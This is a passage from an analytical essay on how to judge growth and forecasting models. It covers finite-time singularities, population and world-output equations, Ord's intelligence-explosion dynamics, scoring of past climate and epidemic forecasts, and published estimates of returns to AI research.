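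Demographers had objected to the equation from the start. Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of them took the paper for a joke and that the theory could not withstand scrutiny. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that fertility and mortality might be enough to explain the growth of fruit fly populations, but that human growth depends on more. According to Sciencing, they also suggested that Coale ask a physicist for help with the equations.

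Coale was right about the forecast, but the usual alternative, the logistic curve, also had a poor record. The biologist Raymond Pearl and others had fitted such curves to human populations, and the world's population passed each ceiling they predicted. Lehman and colleagues criticise Pearl for assuming a slowdown that the data did not show, and von Foerster for using a curve that merely fitted the data and could not allow for a change in the growth pattern. Their own model allows for such a change by letting one parameter change sign, and it predicts that population will level off at 10 to 12 billion. But they fitted the periods before and after the break separately, much as analysts of Kursk fitted each phase of the battle. They could do this only because they had seen where the break was, so in 1960 their model would not have predicted it either.

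### Why some growth equations have a last date

The population equation is one case of

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is any growing quantity and p is the growth exponent. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is 1, the growth rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1), so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. With p = 2, k = 0.1 and A = 1 at the start, the doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 10 years. The solution therefore becomes infinite in year 10, which is a finite-time singularity.

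For any p above 1, the singularity comes at

t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1))

where A₀ is the starting value. The table again uses k = 0.1 and A₀ = 1.

| p | Growth rate when A is 1 | Growth rate when A is 1,000 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.3% | None |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | None |
| 1.1 | 10% | 20% | Year 100 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 316% | Year 20 |
| 2 | 10% | 10,000% | Year 10 |

The date is very sensitive to p when p is near 1. If a researcher estimates p as 1.1 and could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the singularity could come in year 50 or never. Takeoff models use this equation with A as the efficiency of AI software and p derived from how quickly research improves it.

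### From population to world output

In a 1993 paper on population and technology, the economist Michael Kremer gave a better reason for p to be near 2 than von Foerster's vague one about coalitions. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so a larger population has more ideas and advances its technology faster. For most of history, better technology increased the population instead of making people richer. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population, and population is proportional to technology, then population's growth rate is proportional to its own size, and p is 2. Kremer found roughly this pattern in population estimates going back a million years.

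The link from technology to population in Kremer's mechanism broke when richer families began to have fewer children. The mechanism's other link, from people and wealth to new ideas, may still hold. If so, economic output could keep accelerating after population has stopped doing so.

In a 2020 essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman tested this on estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks to the growth equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output. Output still became infinite in nearly all simulations that started from 2019, though he had hoped randomness would make this possible but not inevitable. The median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

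Roodman also ran an out-of-sample test. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward, and recorded the percentile at which actual output fell among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four results since 1990 were low. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

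The 16-year range can't be taken at face value because it covers only chance events and errors in the parameters. It assumes that the equation still holds, and Roodman's own test suggests that it may not. A smooth version of his curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Output was $74 trillion in 2019, so it would have to grow about 11% a year to get there, but it had only doubled since 2000, which is less than 4% a year. Roodman acknowledges the slowdown but thinks it impossible to know whether it is permanent or a pause, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. He reads the infinities as a sign that growth is unstable. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion became a collapse, as in World3.

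A small example in Roodman's essay points to a different weakness. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output per year. Output is technology multiplied by the common level of the other inputs, and over each generation every input rises by the yearly output at the generation's start. The inputs go from 1 to 2, 6 and 42, and yearly output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764. This growth is faster than exponential, but output is finite in every generation. Output becomes infinite only if the economy reinvests continuously, with no delay between a discovery and its use.

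### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out when such an infinity can occur. The paper is about AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any feedback loop.

Ord starts by replacing kA^p with any positive function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time to climb from the present value A₀ to infinity is the sum of these small times:

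t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The solution has a singularity if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A^p and A₀ = 1, the integral is 1/(p − 1) when p is above 1 and infinite otherwise, which matches the table.

With a power of A, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Other functions behave differently. Take

dA/dt = A log A

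and let u be the natural logarithm of A. Then du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. The growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite at every date. Suppose that A starts at 2.72 and initially grows at 10% a year. It reaches 15 in year 10, about 1,600 in year 20 and half a billion in year 30. With p = 2 and the same start, A is infinite in year 10.

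An equation like this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord accepts that this is a special case. Even a weak tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth below this level.

### Generation time

Ord's second argument is much more general. An AI system can't improve its successor continuously. People or machines have to design the successor, train it and put it to work, and only then does its extra ability help with the next one. The time for one trip around the loop is the generation time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth trip and ΔAₙ the gain in A from it. Ord's theorem states that A has a singularity if and only if

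1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
2. ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Each trip adds a finite amount, so A can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many trips fit in before it. That requires the first sum to be finite. If infinitely many trips fit in, A passes every level unless the gains add up to a finite total.

Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum stays finite. Halving the time with each generation is quick enough, since 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, and their sum grows without limit.

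Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose each generation takes a year and squares A, so that A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The average doubling time halves every year, from a year to six months to three months. Someone who saw only the doubling times might expect a singularity, but A is still finite after any number of years.

The theorem concerns what happens in the limit, so it can be a poor guide to speed. Ord compares two loops to show how sharp the threshold is. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. But if A starts at 1 in the first loop, it reaches a number with 620 digits after four generations, which take about two units of time. The second loop needs a million generations,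 and more than 13 units of time, to add 14. Over any period people care about, the loop without a singularity is far faster. Ord doesn't suggest that finite growth is safe, and notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

### Solomonoff's example with a minimum time

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple version of the AI feedback loop in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do all the research that makes computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after it half a year, and so on. The total is

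2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year computers are infinitely fast. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up doesn't need to be this strong. It is enough if the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, though n times as fast is not enough.

Now suppose that every doubling takes at least some minimum time, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The table counts only completed doublings.

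| Minimum time per doubling | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | |
| 1 day | 2,048 times | About 10¹¹³ times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times |

Any minimum on the time the loop takes removes the singularity, and growth becomes exponential once the loop reaches that minimum. If the minimum is a year, progress is fast but people could follow it. If it is a day, speed multiplies by far more than any physical computer could achieve, so some other limit would have to take effect first.

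Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but such short loops change only a small part of the system, and the gains probably run out unless the slower parts improve too. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord's preferred picture has four phases: growth at the pace of human research, acceleration as generation times fall, steady exponential growth at machine speed, and a plateau.

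### Where to expect the failure

Almost nobody who uses these equations expects an infinite result. Their users argue, and Ord agrees, that a model can be good over a limited range. Exponential growth describes bacteria well until they run short of food, and a hyperbola might describe AI progress well until generation times reach their minimum. If AI capability rose ten-thousandfold before then, and the hyperbola predicted the rise better than an exponential, it would have been useful.

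This is a good defence if the modeller states the range in advance. Otherwise it can excuse any failure, as Epstein's remark about "a model of war" did after the Gulf War. Von Foerster and colleagues gave a range, but it was wrong. Their equation had described a roughly thirtyfold rise in population, and it held for about one more doubling. They were more careful about the distant past. The equation dates the first human to some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, and they explained that it assumes people who can communicate, an assumption that fails if one goes back far enough. They gave no comparable reason why it might fail in the future.

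A limit on generation time could have given a latest possible date for the equation to fail. Suppose that every couple had eight children, all of whom survived, and that a generation lasted 25 years. Population would quadruple every generation, growing about 5.5% a year. The equation predicts faster growth than that from 2009 onwards, so anyone could have worked out in 1960 that it would fail by then. It actually failed about 40 years earlier because the number of children people wanted changed, which nobody could have predicted by studying the biology. For AI, the shortest possible training run would likewise give a latest date, but a shortage of chips, data or money might stop the acceleration well before that.

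Ord argues that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity by measuring growth over a limited period, because whether A blows up depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. A could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, and still be finite at every date. This seems right, but someone who wants to know whether AI capability will rise a thousandfold needs f(A) only over that range, and measurements of the first few doublings are at least relevant to the next one.

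The population record suggests plotting the growth rate against the size of A, since that plot showed the break long before the totals did. Tracking each link in the mechanism separately also helps. Birth rates would have been more informative than population, and the AI equivalent is generation time. Ord proposes that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If generation times stopped falling while capability was still rising quickly, that would be early evidence that the acceleration was ending.

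## Scoring a forecast fairly: climate and epidemic models

The population equation of 1960 matched the world's total in the mid-1990s mostly by luck, and a fair scoring method should separate luck from skill. Climate modellers have made progress on this, partly because their forecasts depend on future emissions, which physics can't predict, and they needed a way to judge the physics separately. Epidemic modellers also face the difficulty that people who hear a forecast may act on it and make it false.

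### The equation behind early climate projections

An energy-balance model treats the Earth as a single object that warms when it takes in more energy than it gives off. In its simplest form,

C dT/dt = F − λT

Here T is the warming since the start, in °C. F is the radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add, in watts per square metre. The planet radiates λ more watts per square metre for each degree it warms. C is the planet's heat capacity, most of which is in the oceans. If F stays constant, T settles at F/λ.

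Each doubling of carbon dioxide (CO2) adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. If λ is 1.2, a doubling eventually warms the planet by 3.7/1.2 = 3.1 °C, a figure known as the climate sensitivity. Between 1970 and 2000, CO2 rose from about 325 to 369 parts per million, which is 0.18 of a doubling. That adds 0.68 watts per square metre and eventually 0.57 °C of warming.

Scientists could estimate most of these numbers without using the temperature record. Instruments had tracked atmospheric CO2 since 1958, and the forcing follows from laboratory measurements of how the gas absorbs infrared light. The weakest part is λ, because it depends on how clouds, water vapour and ice respond to warming. But modellers in the early 1970s took their estimates of climate sensitivity from more detailed physical models of the atmosphere instead of fitting them to past warming. Engel, by contrast, estimated his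 coefficients for Iwo Jima from the same battle he was modelling.

### How past warming projections did

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) assessed 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each one only with measurements made after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest. It counted a projection as consistent with the measurements if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

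A projection can fail this test because its equations are wrong or because the modeller guessed the wrong emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing instead of the warming per year. For each model and for the real world, they calculated

implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature)/(change in forcing)

Transient climate response (TCR) is roughly how much the climate has warmed by the time CO2 has doubled, before the oceans have fully adjusted. By this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

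A 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues, which featured in testimony to the US Congress, shows how the correction works. Their "most plausible" scenario overestimated warming by 54%. Its forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because they expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so with the right forcing the model would have overestimated warming by about 21%. More than half of the original error therefore came from the inputs, and the rest is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

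Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a baseline in which the temperature never changes.

| Projection | Skill, warming per year | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, most plausible | 0.48 | 0.79 |
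| UN climate panel, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Correcting the inputs raised the number of consistent projections from 10 to 14 but did not change the average. It helped the later models and hurt several of the earliest. Models from the 1970s often assumed that the planet warms at once, with no delay from the oceans, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. They also tended to leave out every influence except CO2, so their forcing was too low. The two errors cancelled, as the errors in birth and death rates did in World3. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argued in a summary of the study that models are getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". That seems fair for the later models but only partly true of the earliest.

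A baseline of no change is easy to beat in a warming world. By 1990 a better baseline would have been that the recent trend continues, and the later models might have had little advantage over it. The early projections pass a harder test, because many people in 1970 thought the world had been cooling for decades. Those modellers used physics to predict a change of direction before it was visible in the data. World3 has not yet correctly predicted a change of direction.

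Correcting the climate forecasts afterwards was different from Epstein's defence that the Gulf War was not the kind of war his model described, though the two may sound similar. The climate modellers had published the CO2 they assumed, and researchers could estimate the real forcing separately from the warming. Hausfather and colleagues applied the same formula to every projection, including those that looked worse as a result.

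The correction has limits. It assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which fails if forcing suddenly levels off, as in Hansen's low-emissions scenario. Estimates of real forcing are also uncertain, which makes the test lenient. The range for Mitchell's corrected skill, for example, is −0.26 to 0.90. And global average temperature is only one output, so a good score for it doesn't show that a model predicts rainfall well.

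### The equations of an epidemic

The standard toy model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

An infected person would infect β people a day if everyone else were susceptible, and a share γ of the infected recover or die each day. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so dI/dt is close to (β − γ)I, and the number of infected people, I, grows exponentially if β/γ is above 1. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each early patient infects. If it is 2, preventing just over half of all transmission would shrink the epidemic.

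Doctors can measure γ by watching patients, but β depends on how people behave, and modellers usually infer it from the same case counts they want to predict. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that different assumptions about behaviour can fit the same counts about equally well while implying different reproduction numbers. It also cites a 2024 review of COVID-19 models that include behaviour, in which 68% of studies calibrated their models to data but only 25% compared forecasts with data.

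### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014, Ebola was spreading quickly in West Africa. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) extended the trend with a spreadsheet model like the one above, plus an incubation stage. They projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if there were no further action or changes in behaviour. They thought the true number was 2.5 times the reported number, which gave the more famous figure of 1.4 million.

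The World Health Organization's *Ebola Situation Report* (2015) gives 8,622 cases in Liberia and 10,518 in Sierra Leone by 25 January, or 19,140 in total. Since these are reported cases, the fair comparison is with the forecast of 550,000, which was about 29 times too high.

The model's estimates for mid-September were within 9% of the reported cases, but those dates were only 11 to 16 days after the last data used to fit it. Cases were doubling about every 20 days, so this test covered less than one doubling, while the January figure required about six more after the end of September. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, but their own ran for almost five.

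The projection explicitly assumed no further action, but governments did act. In a later review, *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, CDC staff describe how the projection contributed to a US decision to increase aid rapidly. Ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. In Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, Meltzer said the forecasts rested on "the idea that nothing will change".

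The response explains only part of the gap, however. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) found that cases in individual districts grew more slowly than exponentially. This was already true in the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale intervention. Ebola spreads through close contact, mostly within families, so a patient soon runs out of people to infect even when the rest of the country is susceptible. People also became more careful as they learned of the danger.

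Slower growth of this kind follows the equation dA/dt = kA^p with p below 1, where A now stands for the number of cases so far. Suppose there have been 100 cases and the total is growing at 3.5% a day.

| Days later | p = 1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 181 |
| 40 | 400 | 287 |
| 140 | 12,800 | 1,174 |

The difference is about 10% after 20 days, which poor reporting could easily hide. It grows to elevenfold after 140 days, even without foreign aid.

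Other modellers made similar errors. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, found that 18 of the 22 forecasts that assumed no new response were too high. Error rose by 29% for each extra week forecast ahead. It was 90% lower in models that included some way to limit growth, although this could compensate for the missing response as well as for wrong equations. Models with more parameters were not significantly more accurate.

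### Forecasts that change what people do

A public forecast can defeat itself, as the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simple example. A government orders social distancing if a forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many COVID-19 cases. Distancing always keeps cases low, and without it there are always many. A forecast of 90% therefore leads to few cases and a forecast of 10% leads to many, so no single number can be right.

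The forecaster can solve this by making two forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both can be correct whatever the government does, but only one gets tested. The projection of 550,000 Ebola cases was the untested forecast in such a pair, so the outcome alone can't show that it was wrong or that it saved half a million people from infection. CDC staff estimate that isolating patients prevented 9,097 cases in September and October 2014, but that figure also depends on a model of what would otherwise have happened.

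The projection that assumed more patients would be isolated did better. Meltzer and colleagues had projected that the epidemic would almost be over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were effectively isolated by late December. In the week to 25 January, Liberia had 4 new confirmed cases and Sierra Leone had 65. The projected direction was right, and a threshold for isolation can still hold when the projected totals are wrong.

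In a slower scenario, isolation began to increase only in late September, and cases peaked at 1,335 a day. Two weeks at that rate would produce about as many cases as the 19,140 that the two countries had reported by late January. But that scenario had only 21% of patients isolated in the month from 23 September, and CDC's later figures suggest that about 55% really were. Someone would have to rerun the spreadsheet with the real percentages to find out how much of the error came from the equations.

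Conditional forecasts can also be too vague to score. Rivers, Lofgren and colleagues concluded in *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* (2014) that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to halt the epidemic. The epidemic did end, but treatment units, safer burials and changes in behaviour also helped, so its end doesn't contradict their conclusion. A forecast for each combination of measures would have been easier to check.

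### Scoring COVID-19 forecasts

The largest public test of epidemic models began in April 2020, when the CDC and a University of Massachusetts laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams submitted forecasts every week, before anyone knew the outcome. By May 2022 the Hub had more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

The teams gave ranges as well as single numbers, and the scoring rule rewarded narrow ranges that contained the outcome. Suppose a team gives a 95% chance of between 80 and 120 deaths. Its score, where lower is better, is the width of the range (40) plus a penalty of 40 for each death by which the outcome falls outside it. An outcome of 110 scores 40, while an outcome of 130 scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440. A more cautious range of 60 to 140 would score 80 for either outcome. The Hub's measure, the weighted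 interval score, combines several such ranges with the error of the central estimate. Forecasters do best on average by giving the ranges they believe, which removes the incentive Luttwak had to exaggerate.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly US deaths, one to four weeks ahead. One was a baseline in which deaths stay at last week's level, and another was an ensemble that combined the forecasts of all the eligible models. The ensemble and 17 of the other 26 models beat the baseline. The remaining 9, about a third of the 26, did no better than repeating last week's number.

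Forecast error was about 76% higher at four weeks ahead than at one. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week. But the number of models that beat the baseline rose from 11 at one week to 19 at four, because the baseline's own error almost doubled. A model can therefore become less accurate further ahead but more useful relative to the baseline, so a fair score compares the model and the baseline at the same horizon.

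The ensemble had the lowest error of all, 39% below the baseline's. It rarely made the best forecast, but it was the only model that beat the baseline in every location, and its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time. Combining forecasts cancels errors in different directions, but it can't remove an error that all the models share. The models generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling, and so did the ensemble.

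Deaths are relatively easy to forecast because they follow cases by a few weeks. Case forecasts were worse. The abstract of *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models beat the baseline, but the paper's detailed results show that only 7 of 22 beat it for states and 11 for the whole country. While cases were rising in three waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021.

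Another group, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, made projections for months ahead under stated assumptions about things such as vaccination and new variants. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, separated errors due to wrong assumptions from errors due to the models, much as Hausfather and colleagues had done for climate. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant invalidated them. In the weeks when the assumptions were close to the truth, the combined projection had 39% to 58% less error than a no-change baseline, depending on the outcome being predicted. But it correctly projected a rise in only 24% of the periods when the numbers were rising.

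The Delta variant is the most informative case. The scenarios assumed about the right transmissibility, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave and scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues suspect that immunity waned unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour, neither of which the models had captured well.

### How to test a model in advance

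The same procedure can work for any dynamical model, including a model of AI, if the modeller does most of it before the outcome is known.

1. Publish the forecast with its inputs. The modeller should list which quantities come from outside the model, with the assumed values for each year, and release the code. For an AI takeoff model, computing power might be an input and capability an output. Fixing the list early prevents the modeller from later calling every error an input error. If people may act on the forecast, it should have a version for each likely action.

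2. Name the baseline. It should be the best simple rule available at the time, which might be "no change" for deaths next week and "the recent trend continues" for a quantity that has grown steadily for years. The comparison should use the same dates and horizons for both.

3. Set the scoring rule and the result that would count against the model. Someone might write, for example, that the equations have failed if the warming per unit of forcing is more than 30% off after 20 years. The rule should cover all periods, because, as Cramer and colleagues point out, scoring only the turning points rewards a model that is always predicting one. It should also reward informative forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that when predictions influence events, they can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

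4. Rerun the model with the true inputs afterwards, leaving the equations and other parameters alone. The gap between the original forecast and the rerun is the input error, and the gap between the rerun and the outcome is the equation error. For Hansen's 1988 scenario these were roughly 33 and 21 percentage points. If the two gaps have opposite signs, the original forecast may look accurate by luck.

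Rerunning a model with the true inputs is a fair test only if those inputs are measured independently of the outcome. If a modeller re-estimates the transmission rate β from the case counts that the model was supposed to predict, almost any equations will match them well. Records of hospital beds, vaccinations or people's movements would be safer, although they capture only part of what β represents.

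## Checking the assumptions of AI takeoff models

It is too early to score AI takeoff models fully, but people can already inspect their assumptions, a few of which largely determine the models' results. Nearly all the models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity.

### The standard equation

Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

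In AI takeoff models, A is usually the efficiency of software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much of the same work. L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The parameter λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory that quadruples its staff only doubles its rate of discovery, because people try the same things and get in each other's way. β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the same staff improve it half as fast in percentage terms.

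With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI could change this in two steps: better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. If AI systems can do all the research, the amount of labour is computing power C multiplied by software efficiency, so L = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

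dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. It has a finite-time singularity if λ is greater than β.

Most researchers instead report the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Since p − 1 = β(r − 1), p is above 1 exactly when r is. When r is above 1, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling takes less time.

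The table shows how much the results differ just above and just below that threshold. Efficiency starts at 1 and k is 1 a year, so efficiency initially grows at a rate that would multiply it by 2.7 in a year, close to some estimates of the recent pace.

| Year | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

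If λ is 0.5, these values of p correspond to r of 0.83, 1 and 1.25, which are well within the range of published estimates. After a year, the other two curves differ from the middle one by only about 5%, so a year of data on a fully automated laboratory might not be enough to tell which curve it was following. Even the slowest curve gives a thousandfold gain in ten years, which would be remarkable in most industries.

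### What "capability" measures

Anyone who fits this equation has to choose how to measure A, and the choice can change the shape of the curve. Ord's example is computer chess. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by a third every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing about chess favors one over the other.

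In the equation, the same progress has p = 0 on the Elo scale and p = 1 on the other. Claims that AI progress is "accelerating" or "showing diminishing returns" therefore mean little until someone names the scale. Ord shows that whether a singularity occurs depends less on the scale. If one measure becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Two measures can differ on whether there is a singularity only if one of them has a ceiling.

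Software efficiency avoids much of this difficulty because it has a natural scale. Doubling it doubles the number of AI workers that the same chips can run. But Ord points out that the equation then describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He thinks this may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent.

The equation may also be too optimistic. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to any strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

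Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks.

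Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, and they may not resemble a typical week's work in a laboratory.

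Even a correct measure of an AI system's research ability might not measure its other abilities. The feedback loop needs AI systems that are good at improving AI software, and those improvements are relatively easy to check automatically. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that these "narrow" capabilities could accelerate while the broader ones that drive the economy do not. A model of narrow progress shouldn't be used to predict when broader progress will happen without an argument that links the two.

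### How researchers estimate r

Researchers estimate r from years when people did nearly all the research. Dividing Jones's equation by A shows that efficiency grows at the rate δL^λ A^(−β). If this rate holds steady while the research workforce grows, the extra labour must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. It follows that

r = λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency)/(growth rate of research effort)

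Tadepalli, for example, estimates that each year AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86 per year, so r is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

The main published estimates use various fields and measures. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an early one in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) added a fuller model of how far the explosion might go. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Tadepalli collects the figures.

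| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

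Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values above and below 1. The estimates are also not independent. Davidson and Houlden write that their paper and Forethought's draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

Ho and Whitfill criticize the data, including their own. Counting research papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, and counting a laboratory's staff misses the academics whose work it uses. Either omission could bias r if the missing effort grew at a different rate from the measured effort.

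Estimates of how quickly efficiency grows differ even more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates made with different methods. The last column below divides each growth rate by Tadepalli's figure for research effort.

| What improved | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.3 |
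| All software | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All software, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The denominator, growth in research effort, is uncertain too. If research effort includes the chips used for experiments, it has grown about threefold a year. Combining that with the estimate that efficiency also grows threefold a year, Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1. The method also assumes steady growth, which may have ended. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding assistance had risen 100-fold in six months.

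Even a precise r would not determine the date of the singularity. r is 1.2 if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, and also if λ is 0.9 and β is 0.75, and both pairs fit a history of steady growth equally well. But p is 1.05 for the first pair and 1.15 for the second, so with k at 1 the singularity comes in year 20 for the first and before year 7 for the second. Richardson's budget totals left the same kind of ambiguity.

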